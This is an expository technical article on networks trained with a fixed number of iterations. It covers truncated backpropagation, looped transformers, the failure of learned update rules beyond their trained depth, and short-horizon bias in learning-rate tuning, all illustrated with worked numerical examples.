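# Networks trained on a limited number of iterations, and what happens when they run for longer

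## Iterative computation and the three places where training cuts it short

An iterative method reaches an answer by applying one step over and over. Newton's method, for example, finds the square root of x by repeatedly replacing a guess z with the average of z and x/z. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the first three steps give 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, and the fourth gives a value that agrees with √2 to eleven decimal places. From a first guess of 100, four steps only reach 6.36, so the number of steps needed depends on the problem and the starting point.

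A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures the network's error with a loss, calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Many networks are iterative, which means that the weights define one step and the network repeats that step on its own output before giving an answer. Each repetition adds to the computation that training needs, so developers train with a limited number of repetitions, and the weights come to suit that number. Someone who later runs the network for more steps, hoping for a better answer, may be relying on behaviour that training did not shape.

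An iterative computation has the general form z_(t+1) = f(z_t, x), where x is the input, z_t is the state after t steps and f is the update rule. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) points out that this recurrence covers cases that look quite different. In a recurrent network, the state is a vector of internal activity. When someone tunes a learning rate (the size of each weight change in training), the state is all the weights of the network being trained, and f is one training update. A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written update with a small neural network.

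### Where an iteration goes

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Newton's rule for x = 2 has one at √2, since the average of √2 and 2/√2 is √2. The residual, f(z, x) − z, is the change that the next step will make to the state. For Newton's rule, it is −0.083 at the guess 1.5 and about −0.000002 two steps later. The residual can be small even when the error is large, if the rule converges slowly. The rule z → 0.99z + 0.01 has its fixed point at 1, so the error at z = 0 is 1, but the residual there is only 0.01.

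The derivative of f with respect to the state determines how one step changes a small error. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule (z + 1)/2 as an example. Its derivative is ½, so each step halves the distance to the fixed point at 1. Starting from 9, the states are 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. The paper calls such a system path independent because it ends in the same place from any start. The rule z + 1 has derivative 1 and no fixed point, so its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

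When the state has many components, the derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. For example, a Jacobian with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral radius 0.9. After ten steps, an error along the first direction shrinks to 35% of its original size, and an error along the second shrinks to 0.1%. If the spectral radius is below 1 at a fixed point, small errors near that point eventually die out.

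A contraction satisfies a stricter condition, because it brings any two states closer together at every step. The rule (z + 1)/2 turns the states 9 and −7, which lie 16 apart, into 5 and −3, which lie 8 apart. A contraction has exactly one fixed point and reaches it from any starting state, but most networks in use are not guaranteed to do this. The difference between the two conditions matters for short runs, because the spectral radius describes long-run behavior and training may cover only the first few steps. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 10 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left has a spectral radius of 0.5. Yet an error of 1 in the second component grows to about 10 after one step, is still about 5 after four, and doesn't drop below 0.2 until the tenth.

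Newton's rule also uses x at every step, not just as a first guess. In a network, this is called input injection. Repeatedly applying the rule (z + x)/2 gives a result that settles at 3 for x = 3 and at 8 for x = 8. If x is only the starting state and the rule is (z + 1)/2, the result settles at 1 for every x. Hence, as Anil and colleagues observe, a path-independent network without input injection could only compute a constant. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, give the same reason for the design of Huginn, a language model that passes its internal state through one block of layers many times. They compare it with gradient descent, which also needs the data at each step.

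### Why training stops early

The same weights act at every step, so the gradient has to combine their effects from every step. The usual method, backpropagation through time, unrolls the repeated steps into one long computation, such as z_3 = f(f(f(z_0))), and applies the chain rule from the end back to the beginning. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) describes this as treating the recurrent network as a deep one with a layer for each step.

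A rule with one adjustable number w shows how it works. Let z_(t+1) = 0.9z_t + w, with z_0 = 0. Three steps give z_3 = 2.71w, and the derivative with respect to w, 2.71, is a sum with one term per step: 1 from the last step, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the first. Earlier steps contribute less because their effect passes through more factors of 0.9, which is the Jacobian here. With many steps the state approaches 10w and the derivative approaches 10. For a general rule and K steps the sum is

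dz_K/dw = Σ J_K · J_(K−1) ··· J_(t+1) · ∂f_t/∂w, for t = 1 to K,

where J_t is the Jacobian at step t and ∂f_t/∂w is the direct effect of the weights at that step alone. The last term, for t = K, has no Jacobian factor at all.

Memory is one limit on K. The chain rule uses the intermediate results of every step, so the computer has to store them until the backward pass, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) gives this as a reason why developers train and evaluate nearly all such models at a preset number of layers. Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for L layers to order √L by storing only some results and using extra computation to recreate the rest.

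Long unrolls also make training slow. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the backward pass through a step as twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so a step that only runs forward takes a third of the arithmetic of one that runs in both directions. The weights also change only once per complete unroll. Far more computation is needed when the iteration is itself a training run. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) note that tuning a learning rate by gradient descent can take thousands of updates, each of which unrolls the whole inner training.

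Even with unlimited memory and time, long products of Jacobians can vanish or explode. In the example above, the contribution from 100 steps back is multiplied by 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003. With 1.1 instead of 0.9, the factor is about 13,800. Pascanu and colleagues show that products of matrices behave the same way. In a linear network, distant contributions vanish if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and they can explode only if it is above 1. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) differentiated through a physics simulation of a walking robot. The loss looked smooth when averaged over random samples, but the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. This made the gradients of little use for descent, even though they were correct derivatives.

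### Three cuts

Authors use the word truncation for three different economies. They often occur together, but they cause different errors.

*The forward run stops after K steps*, where K is the trained depth. Even if the gradient is exact, the loss measures only z_K and not the states after it. For example, the rule 0.9z + w has a long-run value of 1 when w = 0.1. If training instead compares z_3 with 1, it reaches zero loss at w = 0.369. The fourth step then gives 1.27, and the state keeps rising towards 3.69.

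In practice, K may be a fixed count or a maximum. An equilibrium model is a network whose output should be the fixed point of its update rule, and Bai and colleagues stop its solver when the residual falls below a tolerance or the iterations reach a maximum. The Tiny Recursive Model, a small network for puzzles such as Sudoku, uses a fixed count. According to *Resample the Answer* (2026), it runs 16 "supervision steps", each with three rounds of seven updates, for a total of 336 applications of one two-layer network.

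*The gradient covers only the last few steps.* The run goes to its full length and keeps its state, but only the last B terms of the sum above remain. If 0.9z + w runs for 100 steps and the gradient covers three, the derivative comes out as 2.71 instead of 10. In this benign case, the sign is right, the size is about a quarter of what it should be, and descent still ends at w = 0.1. Aicher and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, prove that the error shrinks geometrically as B grows if the backward signal also decays geometrically. An iteration close to a stable fixed point meets this condition. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model trained with only a few loops may never come close to such a point, and that a biased gradient enters every update, with a cumulative effect that nobody has worked out.

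When early and late contributions have opposite signs, the shortened gradient can point the wrong way. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, built such a case and compared it to adjusting the daily dose of a drug that helps at first and harms later. A row of 23 units passes a signal along. The 10 units nearest the output push the output up and the 13 farther away push it down, so the late effect outweighs the early one. Training diverged when the gradient was cut to 10 steps and even to 100, although the signal needs only 23 to travel the row. It converged only at 200. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because the gradient still has the wrong sign.

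The share of the gradient that truncation drops varies widely between real models. Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured the size of the dropped part relative to the full gradient on finished models. For Huginn, run for 32 loops with the last 8 kept, it was 36%, measured over part of the looped block. For a small converted model whose state settles within a couple of passes, keeping 4 of 8 loops lost 1.5%. In Ouro, another looped language model, the gradient signal grows as it travels backward, and keeping two of the four loops would lose 81%. These percentages do not measure harm to the finished model. Merin tested whether they predict the harm from truncation better than the number of loops kept does, and found no sign that they do, though the test was small.

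*The objective covers only a short part of training.* A developer tuning a learning rate cares how the network performs at the end of training, perhaps after a hundred thousand updates, but has only enough compute to score it after a few hundred. This favors settings that do well early and badly later, which Wu and colleagues call short-horizon bias. A more accurate gradient doesn't remove the bias, because even the exact gradient of the short objective leads to the wrong learning rate.

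This can look the same on paper as a short forward run, because the loss depends on z_K in both cases. The two differ in how the result is used. A puzzle solver can also stop at K after training, and its answer then comes from the iteration that training optimized. A learning rate tuned over a few hundred updates cannot be used this way, because the network still needs the remaining updates. The difference is clear in online tuning, where the inner training runs its full length and only the score for each adjustment of the learning rate is based on a few updates ahead.

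The literature does not always distinguish these; Vicol and colleagues, for example, treat "truncation, or short horizon, bias" as one problem. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can leave another in place. Tallec and Ollivier cut the gradient at random points and enlarge the remaining terms so that the estimate equals the full gradient on average. This removes the bias from cutting the gradient, but it doesn't help when the loss stops at K, because even the full gradient of that loss ignores later iterations.

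### Which families are affected

| Family | State z | Forward run stops at K | Gradient covers only the last steps | Objective has a short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rates | Weights of the network in training | In offline tuning | Not necessarily | Yes, the main difficulty |
| Learned optimizers | The same weights | In many set-ups | Often, in windows | Often |
| Equilibrium models | Internal activity | Yes, at a tolerance or a ceiling | In cheaper approximations | Only if use exceeds K |
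| Samplers | A partly formed image or other sample | When trained for a set number of steps | Sometimes | Only if use exceeds K |
| Recurrent puzzle solvers | Working state and current answer | Yes | Often, down to the last round | Only if use exceeds K |
| Looped language models | A vector for each token | Yes, at a fixed or random count | Often | Only if use exceeds K |

A sampler turns random noise into an image by repeated correction. Standard training teaches single corrections without unrolling the sequence, and the forward cut applies when someone trains or tunes the sampler for a particular small number of steps. Equilibrium models can avoid the gradient cut entirely if the solver reaches an exact fixed point, because the infinite sum of contributions then has a closed form, (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂w. With J = 0.9 and ∂f/∂w = 1, this gives 10, as before.

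Looped language models differ in where the loss is applied and how far back the gradient reaches during training. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops for Huginn at random, with a mean of about 32 and a long tail of larger values. They sent the gradient through only the last 8 loops, which keeps peak memory the same regardless of the total number. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro with at most four loops and a loss at every one. The survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), *Looped Transformers*, treats the placement of the loss and the reach of the gradient as separate choices because a loss on the last state alone can still send gradients through every loop. Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, report that shortening the gradient's reach saved roughly 30% of the training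 arithmetic per token, though each additional loop then improved the model less.

### Step K + 1

When K is fixed, training applies f to the states z_0 through z_(K−1). The state z_K goes only to the output layer, so the loss places no direct condition on f(z_K, x). If z_K happens to lie near a fixed point with spectral radius below 1, another step changes the state little, and further steps bring it closer to the fixed point. If z_K is only a point where the output was right, as in the example with w = 0.369, the next step moves the state past it.

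Both outcomes occur in trained networks. Anil and colleagues found that path-independent networks generally gained accuracy when run beyond their trained depth, while path-dependent ones lost it. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), every language model trained at a fixed loop count performed best at that count, and the performance of the one trained with nine loops dropped severely at twelve. Choosing K at random during training, as in Huginn, widens the range of loop counts covered, but that range still has an upper limit. Le and colleagues caution that improvement with more loops inside the range is not evidence about loops outside it. The question for each family is therefore what the update rule does to z_K at step K + 1, and what in its training could have determined that.

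## How a loss measured after K steps selects the wrong update rule

The earlier example, 0.9z + w, had one adjustable number. With two, many different rules reach zero loss at step K, and nearly all of them go wrong later. Let the state start at z_0 = 0, let the target be x, and let the update rule be z_(t+1) = a·z_t + b·x. Each step multiplies the current state by a and adds bx, so after K steps

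z_K = bx(1 + a + a² + … + a^(K−1)) = bx(1 − a^K)/(1 − a).

The loss at step K is zero whenever b(1 − a^K)/(1 − a) = 1. Every a from 0 to 1 has a b that satisfies this equation (at a = 1 the sum is K, so b = 1/K). For a < 1, the rule's fixed point is bx/(1 − a), which equals x/(1 − a^K) for these pairs. It equals the target only if a = 0. All the pairs below have zero loss at their trained depth.

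| K | a | b | State after K steps | State after 2K steps | Long-run state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | x | 1.25x | 1.33x |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.502 | x | 1.004x | 1.004x |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.176 | x | 1.43x | 1.76x |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | x | 2x | grows without end |
| any | 0 | 1 | x | x | x |

With a = 0.5, raising K from 2 to 8 cuts the long-run error from 33% to 0.4%, because the error depends on a^K. But a larger K does not rule out slower rules. With a = 0.9, the value is still changing at step 8. With a = 1, the rule adds x/8 at every step, so the value reaches the target at step 8 and then continues past it.

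### Ties

The good rule and the bad ones all have the same loss at step K, so where training ends up depends on where it started. For K = 2 and x = 1, the final state is b(1 + a), and gradient descent with very small steps keeps (1 + a)² − b² constant. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, it reaches zero loss at a ≈ 0.27, where the long-run state is 1.08. Starting from a = 0.9 and b = 0, it also reaches zero loss, but at a ≈ 0.97, where the long-run state is about 15.

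Large networks vary between training runs in a way that is consistent with this. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares networks that add binary numbers, some with ordinary layers and some that repeat one block 20 times. On numbers longer than those in training, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.009 and 0.005 for the ordinary networks, and 0.087 for the looped networks. Some looped runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others collapsed soon after them. The accuracy curves use each model's best loop count, so a badly chosen stopping point does not explain the spread. Still, longer numbers change the problem as well as the number of steps it needs, so this is only indirect evidence of ties.

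Scoring more than one step can break a tie. If z_K and z_(K+1) both equal x, then x is a fixed point, and in the one-variable family this leaves only a = 0. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, averaged the loss over the last 5, 10 or 15 loops while training a one-layer transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. Even so, models trained with a low maximum, such as 12 loops, tended to diverge when run past it, while those trained with more loops found a stable fixed point. A network that fits its targets only approximately can drift a little at every scored step, and over a short run that drift adds little to the loss.

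Another way is to penalise the movement in the last step. For the four rules with K = 8 and a = 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, that movement is 0, 0.004x, 0.084x and 0.125x, so the penalty ranks them correctly. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, tested such a penalty on small recurrent networks trained for 16 steps. With the penalty, their model solved 34% of Sudoku puzzles from the first difficulty level beyond its training, at the best number of steps, while the same architecture without it solved 3%. Small disturbances to the state shrank by about 6% per step with the penalty and grew by about 10% without it. However, settling does not guarantee a right answer. A variant without the connections along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes settled most strongly of all but solved no puzzles.

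### When the wrong rule scores better

When two update rules have the same loss after K steps, a penalty can favor one of them without raising that loss. The problem is worse when the rule that is right in the long run has a strictly higher loss after K steps, which can be called true bias. More data and a better optimizer then bring training closer to the wrong rule. Short-horizon bias in learning rates is an example.

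The widely used optimizer Muon provides a one-variable example. It replaces each update matrix with a nearby one whose singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions) are all close to 1. It does this by applying a polynomial to the matrix several times, which applies the same polynomial to every singular value. A classical choice is (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, which converges to 1 from any start between 0 and 1. It is slow at first because it multiplies a small value by only 1.875 per step.

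Muon instead uses 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, a polynomial found by numerical search to reach a rough answer in few steps. It multiplies small values by about 3.44 but maps 1 to 0.70, so 1 is not a fixed point. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rule beats the classical one when the steps are few, then stalls at an error of about 0.3. In a hand calculation starting from 0.01, the tuned rule gives 0.70 after five steps and the classical rule gives 0.23. After ten steps, the classical rule has reached 1.00, while the tuned rule oscillates between roughly 0.7 and 1.1.

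Muon always stops after five steps, when the bias does little harm. Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization*, show that five tuned steps never produce a value above 1.25, or one below two-thirds of the value they started from. They prove that these bounds are enough for Muon to bring a sufficiently wide two-layer network to any chosen training loss. PyTorch uses the tuned coefficients and five steps by default.

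The same tradeoff exists in signal recovery. Giryes, Eldar and colleagues (2016), in *Tradeoffs between Convergence Speed and Reconstruction Accuracy in Inverse Problems*, prove that a modified iteration can get close to the answer in fewer steps if the user accepts additional final error. The conflict comes partly from using one rule for every step, as a network that repeats one set of weights must. Amsel and colleagues let the polynomial change from step to step, and prove that picking the best one at each step is optimal for the whole run. A ten-step run therefore starts with the same five polynomials as a five-step run, so choosing them for five steps does not make the longer run worse.

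### Graph connectivity

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of true bias in a trained network. The network's task is to decide, for every pair of vertices in a graph, whether a path connects them. If edges join vertex 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, then 1 and 3 are connected even if no edge joins them directly.

The input is a matrix P built from the graph. On a path, each inner vertex has weight ½ on itself and ¼ on each neighbour, and each end vertex has ¾ on itself and ¼ on its one neighbour. The rows sum to 1, so the entries of P^m are the probabilities that a random walk goes from one vertex to another in m steps. The entry for two vertices in separate components (the connected pieces of the graph) is always 0. Every entry within a component of s vertices approaches 1/s as m grows. The training target, Π, is the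 matrix of these limits.

The network repeats one simplified, linear attention block. Each loop multiplies three copies of the state together, with weight matrices W and V in between, and rescales each row to sum to 1. If W and V are identity matrices, each loop cubes the state. Starting from P, three loops give P^27 and six give P^729, so each loop triples the distance information travels.

Let N be the number of vertices and E the matrix with 1/N in every entry, which treats all pairs alike. Training starts from weights that multiply this uniform part of the state by one positive number and everything else by another. Because relabeling the vertices does not change the training distribution, gradient descent preserves this form, and the output depends on only one ratio, γ. It compares how strongly the two matrices together amplify the graph-dependent part with how strongly they amplify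 the uniform part. After t loops the state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

This is exactly the random walk when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1, every loop also moves all the entries towards 1/N, including those that should stay at zero.

Theorem 1 gives the value that training reaches. Write q for γ^((3^K − 1)/2), the factor in front of the graph-dependent part at the trained depth. The difference between the output and the target splits into two perpendicular pieces, and the loss becomes

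½[κ(1 − q)² + δq²].

Here κ is the average number of components minus one, and δ is the average squared error left in P^(3^K) because the walk has not finished spreading. Lowering q shrinks that leftover error but blurs the components together. At q = 1 the blurring term is at the bottom of its parabola, so a small reduction costs almost nothing, while the leftover error falls at once. The best q is therefore below 1 whenever δ is above zero. It equals κ/(κ + δ), which corresponds to

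γ* = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1)).

The theorem states that gradient descent converges to this ratio exponentially fast, in the limit of tiny steps and with the exact average loss. The network can represent the pure random walk, but training moves away from it.

### The range of useful depths

To read out an answer, the network divides entry (i, j) of the final state by the geometric mean of diagonal entries (i, i) and (j, j). It predicts a connection if the result exceeds a threshold τ. The paper's Proposition 1 gives a range of test depths T at which the network classifies every pair correctly. The argument is short when τ = ½. Let m = 3^T and u = γ*^((m − 1)/2). Then the final state is uP^m + (1 − u)E.

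*A network with too few loops misses real connections.* Let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of P below 1, which controls how slowly the walk spreads. Within a component of s vertices, the entries of P^m lie within ρ^m of 1/s. The score of a connected pair is therefore at least (1/s − ρ^m)/(1/s + ρ^m), and the uniform part can only raise it. This bound exceeds ½ once ρ^m is below 1/(3s). The minimum number of loops depends only on the test graph and the threshold, not on training.

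*Too many loops produce false connections.* A pair in different components has the entry (1 − u)/N, while the diagonal entries are at least u/s + (1 − u)/N, where s is now the size of the largest component. The pair's score stays below ½ as long as (1 − u)/N is less than u/s. Since γ* is below 1, u shrinks towards zero as the loops continue, and eventually the network predicts that every vertex is connected to every other. If the test graph is connected, this prediction is correct, so there is no upper limit on the number of loops.

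For a general threshold, the two conditions on T are

log[s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] / (−log ρ) < 3^T < 1 + (3^K − 1)/log(1 + δ/κ) · log[1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)].

Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a block with K = 3 on graphs made of eight separate 4-vertex paths, and tested it on two 16-vertex paths. It recovered every connection at T = 6 but failed with too few or too many loops. The paper does not give the guaranteed range for this example, so the numbers here are calculated from its formulas with τ = ½. The training graphs have eight components, so κ = 7. The slowest eigenvalue of a 4-vertex path is 0.854, which leaves δ ≈ 0.00155 after 27 steps and gives γ* as 0.999983. For the test paths, ρ = 0.990. The range is then 5.46 to 10.71, so the formulas guarantee success from T = 6 to T = 10. Putting γ* directly into the equation for H_t shows that the block also succeeds at T = 5, but misses connections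 at T = 4 and predicts false ones at T = 11.

The biased rule is selected because its loss at K = 3 is only 0.02% lower than with γ = 1. If the state is E + g(Π − E), where g is the factor on the graph-dependent part, the cubing in the next loop turns g into γg³. The exponent of γ in g therefore roughly triples with every loop, and g falls from 0.9998 after three loops to 0.61 after ten and 0.22 after eleven. With γ = 1, the right answer, g = 1, is a fixed point, but the derivative there is 3, so small errors triple with each loop instead of dying out. If the right answer were stable, a bias this small would cause only a small permanent error.

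A larger K leaves a smaller δ and brings γ* closer to 1. For K = 2, the same calculation gives a range whose upper end, 4.49, is below its lower end, 5.46, and no number of loops solves the two 16-vertex paths. For K = 4, the upper end rises to 27.3. It rises this fast because δ shrinks exponentially in 3^K, but the guarantee also requires extreme precision, since at K = 4 γ* differs from 1 by about two parts in ten trillion. If training stopped slightly early, with γ still a little below γ*, much of that range would be lost.

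### Experiments and limits

Yang, Huang and colleagues also trained on 8,192 random graphs with 128 vertices and an average of 0.8 neighbours per vertex, using K = 2, 3 and 4. They tested on new random graphs of three densities. Accuracy first rose with the number of loops and then fell. The useful range widened as K increased, and it was wider than the formulas guarantee. The weights here were computed to 100 decimal digits, which avoids the precision problem that ordinary training would face.

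In experiments on longer paths, the difficulty of the training data mattered as much as K. With K fixed at 5, a model trained on 13-vertex paths solved all path lengths up to 1,000. One trained on 34-vertex paths solved lengths only up to 56, and one trained on 93-vertex paths only up to 32, well short of its own training length. Harder training graphs leave more of the computation unfinished at step K, which increases δ and hence the bias. Raising K to 7 let the model trained on 34-vertex paths solve every length up to 4,096, the longest tested. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each model was run at the depth that gave its best test result.

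An earlier study of the same task, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025), found a related effect in transformers with separate weights for each layer. It proves that a simplified L-layer model can handle graphs in which connected vertices are at most 3^L steps apart. Training graphs within that limit favour the algorithm that follows paths. If too many graphs exceed it, training strengthens a shortcut that predicts a connection when both vertices have many neighbours. Restricting the data to graphs within the limit made the models learn the algorithm. In both studies, the part of the task that the network cannot finish in its trained depth pushes the weights towards a crude average over the whole graph.

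Training with more loops is not always practical or even useful. If γ starts below 1, the factor γ^((3^K − 1)/2) also multiplies the training signal. At K = 6 the exponent is 364, so a starting value of 0.96 leaves less than a millionth of the signal. Yang, Huang and colleagues found that gradient descent from roughly that start reached the optimum for K up to 4 but barely moved for K = 6 and 8, even with separately tuned learning rates. When γ started at 0.999, networks with K = 4, 6 and 8 all solved the full set of test graphs on the same small budget. Part of that success came from the initial weights, which were so close to the pure random walk that they already solved fairly hard graphs before training.

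The theorem covers only linear attention without softmax, trained on one task from symmetric positive starting weights using the exact average loss. The experiments on random graphs and long paths share that symmetry, so they test the formulas more than the assumptions. Separate runs that trained all 32,768 weights with the Adam optimizer on small batches also did best at a moderate K when γ started near 0.96. The block also has no input injection, and for any γ below 1 its long-run output is the constant E for every graph, as expected from Anil and colleagues' argument.

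A loss measured after a fixed number of loops does not always favor a wrong rule. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, trained a similar linear block to find the direction in which a set of data vectors X varies most. The power method finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by XXᵀ and rescaling it. The loss depended only on the output after L loops, yet they prove that gradient descent converges to exactly this method, with one multiplication per loop.

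The learned weights show why reducing the loss after L loops also speeds up the later loops here. Each loop replaces the vector y by y + c·XXᵀy and rescales it, and training makes c ever larger. Every positive c eventually leads to the right direction, since it preserves the order of the eigenvalues, and a larger c gets there faster. The loss after L loops stays above zero even at the optimum, because L multiplications are too few to reach that direction exactly, and further loops bring y closer to it.

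## Short-horizon bias in tuned learning rates

In gradient descent, each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − αg, where g is the gradient and α is the learning rate. Meta-optimization trains α as well. It runs K training steps from some starting weights, measures the loss, calculates how the loss changes with α, and adjusts α slightly to reduce the loss. Then it returns to the starting weights and repeats. The measured loss is the meta-objective, and K is its horizon.

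With only one rate to tune, the derivative can be computed during training. Let u be the derivative of θ with respect to α, starting at 0. Each step replaces u with u − g − αHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the end, the dot product of u and the gradient gives the slope of the meta-objective. This slope is exact, and memory use does not grow with K. Wu and colleagues tuned their networks this way, so the failures they report come from the short objective, not from truncating the gradient computation.

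### The noisy quadratic problem

Real training computes each gradient on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data, so the gradient is noisy. Wu and colleagues study this noise in a bowl-shaped loss, ½Σh_iθ_i², where h_i is the curvature in direction i. At each step the optimizer receives the gradient h_i(θ_i − c_i), where c_i is a random number with mean 0 and variance σ_i². The noise moves the apparent minimum at every step but leaves the curvature unchanged.

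For gradient descent without momentum, the mean m and variance V of each coordinate follow two simple rules:

m → (1 − αh)m

V → (1 − αh)²V + α²h²σ²

The expected loss above the minimum is ½Σh(m² + V), where h is the curvature in each direction, and m and V are the mean and variance of the weight's displacement from the minimum in that direction. With learning rate α, the mean displacement shrinks fastest when αh is close to 1 and diverges when αh exceeds 2, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate. Each step also adds noise to the weights, and the variance it adds grows with the square of the learning rate. A high learning rate therefore speeds up progress in the shallow directions but adds noise in the steep ones.

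### Two directions

Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the noise variance is 1 in the steep direction and 0 in the shallow one, and training starts at (0, 10). We calculated the losses below from the two rules.

| Learning rate | Steps | Loss in steep direction | Loss in shallow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
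| 1 | 320 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1 for 300 steps, then 0.1 for 20 | 320 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

In a ten-step test, a learning rate of 0.1 performs best. At a rate of 1, the steep coordinate jumps to the latest noisy minimum, which adds 0.50 to the loss, while the shallow coordinate moves only 1% closer to the minimum per step. But twenty steps at a low rate remove nearly all of the noise, and a short period of training cannot make up for 300 slow steps in the shallow direction.

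A longer horizon is not always enough. In the fourth row, rate 1 still looks worse than 0.1 after 320 steps, because its benefit appears only once the rate drops. A test that includes the drop can be much shorter. Ten steps at rate 1 followed by twenty at 0.1 give a loss of 0.43, compared with 0.50 for thirty steps at 0.1.

The greedy learning rate has the shortest possible horizon because it minimizes the loss after one step. It equals Σh²A / Σh³(A + σ²), where A = m² + V. In this example, it starts at 0.01 and never rises above 0.02, and the loss is still about 0.45 after 320 steps.

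Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison in 1,000 dimensions with a wide range of curvatures. They also tuned momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. After 250 steps, the greedy schedule had an expected loss of 63.86, the best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate. The greedy schedule cut the rate almost immediately and then made little progress in the shallow directions.

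### Why the bias needs noise and uneven curvature

With a single direction, the greedy rate is best over any horizon. The two rules combine into A → (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ², so a smaller A now means an equal or smaller A at every later step, whatever rates follow. For h = 1, σ² = 1 and A = 100, the greedy rates are 0.99, 0.50, 0.33 and so on, which amounts to averaging all the noisy minima seen so far. The greedy rate is also best with many directions if they share the same curvature and noise.

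When curvatures differ, the total loss no longer determines how quickly further training can reduce it. After ten steps in the example above, the run at rate 0.1 has the lower total loss, but most of that loss lies in the direction where further progress is slow.

Without noise, there is no reason to lower the learning rate early. Wu and colleagues note that the greedy choice is again optimal in this case if it sets both the rate and the momentum. The method is then equivalent to conjugate gradient, a classical algorithm that achieves the lowest loss any gradient-based optimizer can reach at each step. When they repeated the 1,000-dimensional experiment without noise, the greedy and optimized schedules matched.

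Without momentum, the bias can appear even when there is no noise. In an example with the same curvatures, 1 and 0.01, and a starting point of (1, 10), a step at rate 1 removes the error in the steep direction. A step at rate 100 then removes the error in the shallow direction, so the loss is zero after two steps. The greedy rates are 1.01 and 50.5. They give a loss 0.00005 lower after the first step, but leave a loss of 0.24 after the second. The claim that the bias requires noise therefore holds for a fixed quadratic loss and an optimizer that also tunes its momentum.

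### Experiments on networks

Wu and colleagues first tuned a learning rate schedule for a small network trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The rate at step t was α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β, and meta-optimization chose the initial rate α₀ and the decay exponent β for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The exponent chosen for the shortest horizon was more than 100 times larger than the one for the longest. When they ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times higher. Classification errors differed less, but even the schedule tuned for 1,000 steps had noticeably worse test error than those tuned for longer horizons.

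Part of this gap comes from extending the formula far beyond the steps that the meta-objective scored. Halving the rate within 100 steps can be sensible, but it requires a β of 35, which by step 20,000 would have divided the rate by about 3 × 10²⁴ and stopped training altogether.

Online tuning avoids that extrapolation because it keeps adjusting the rate while the network trains. Wu and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images, looking five steps ahead. They adjusted the rate and momentum 100 times for every ten training steps. The learning rate quickly fell to a very small value, even from widely different starting values, and progress slowed. A hand-tuned fixed rate did much better. Adapting more often does not help because every adjustment is biased toward reducing noise now.

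Using one mini-batch for all five steps removed the noise from the lookahead but caused the opposite failure. The learning rates became very large and training was unstable. Repeated steps on one mini-batch can fit that sample without any penalty for increasing the loss on the rest of the data.

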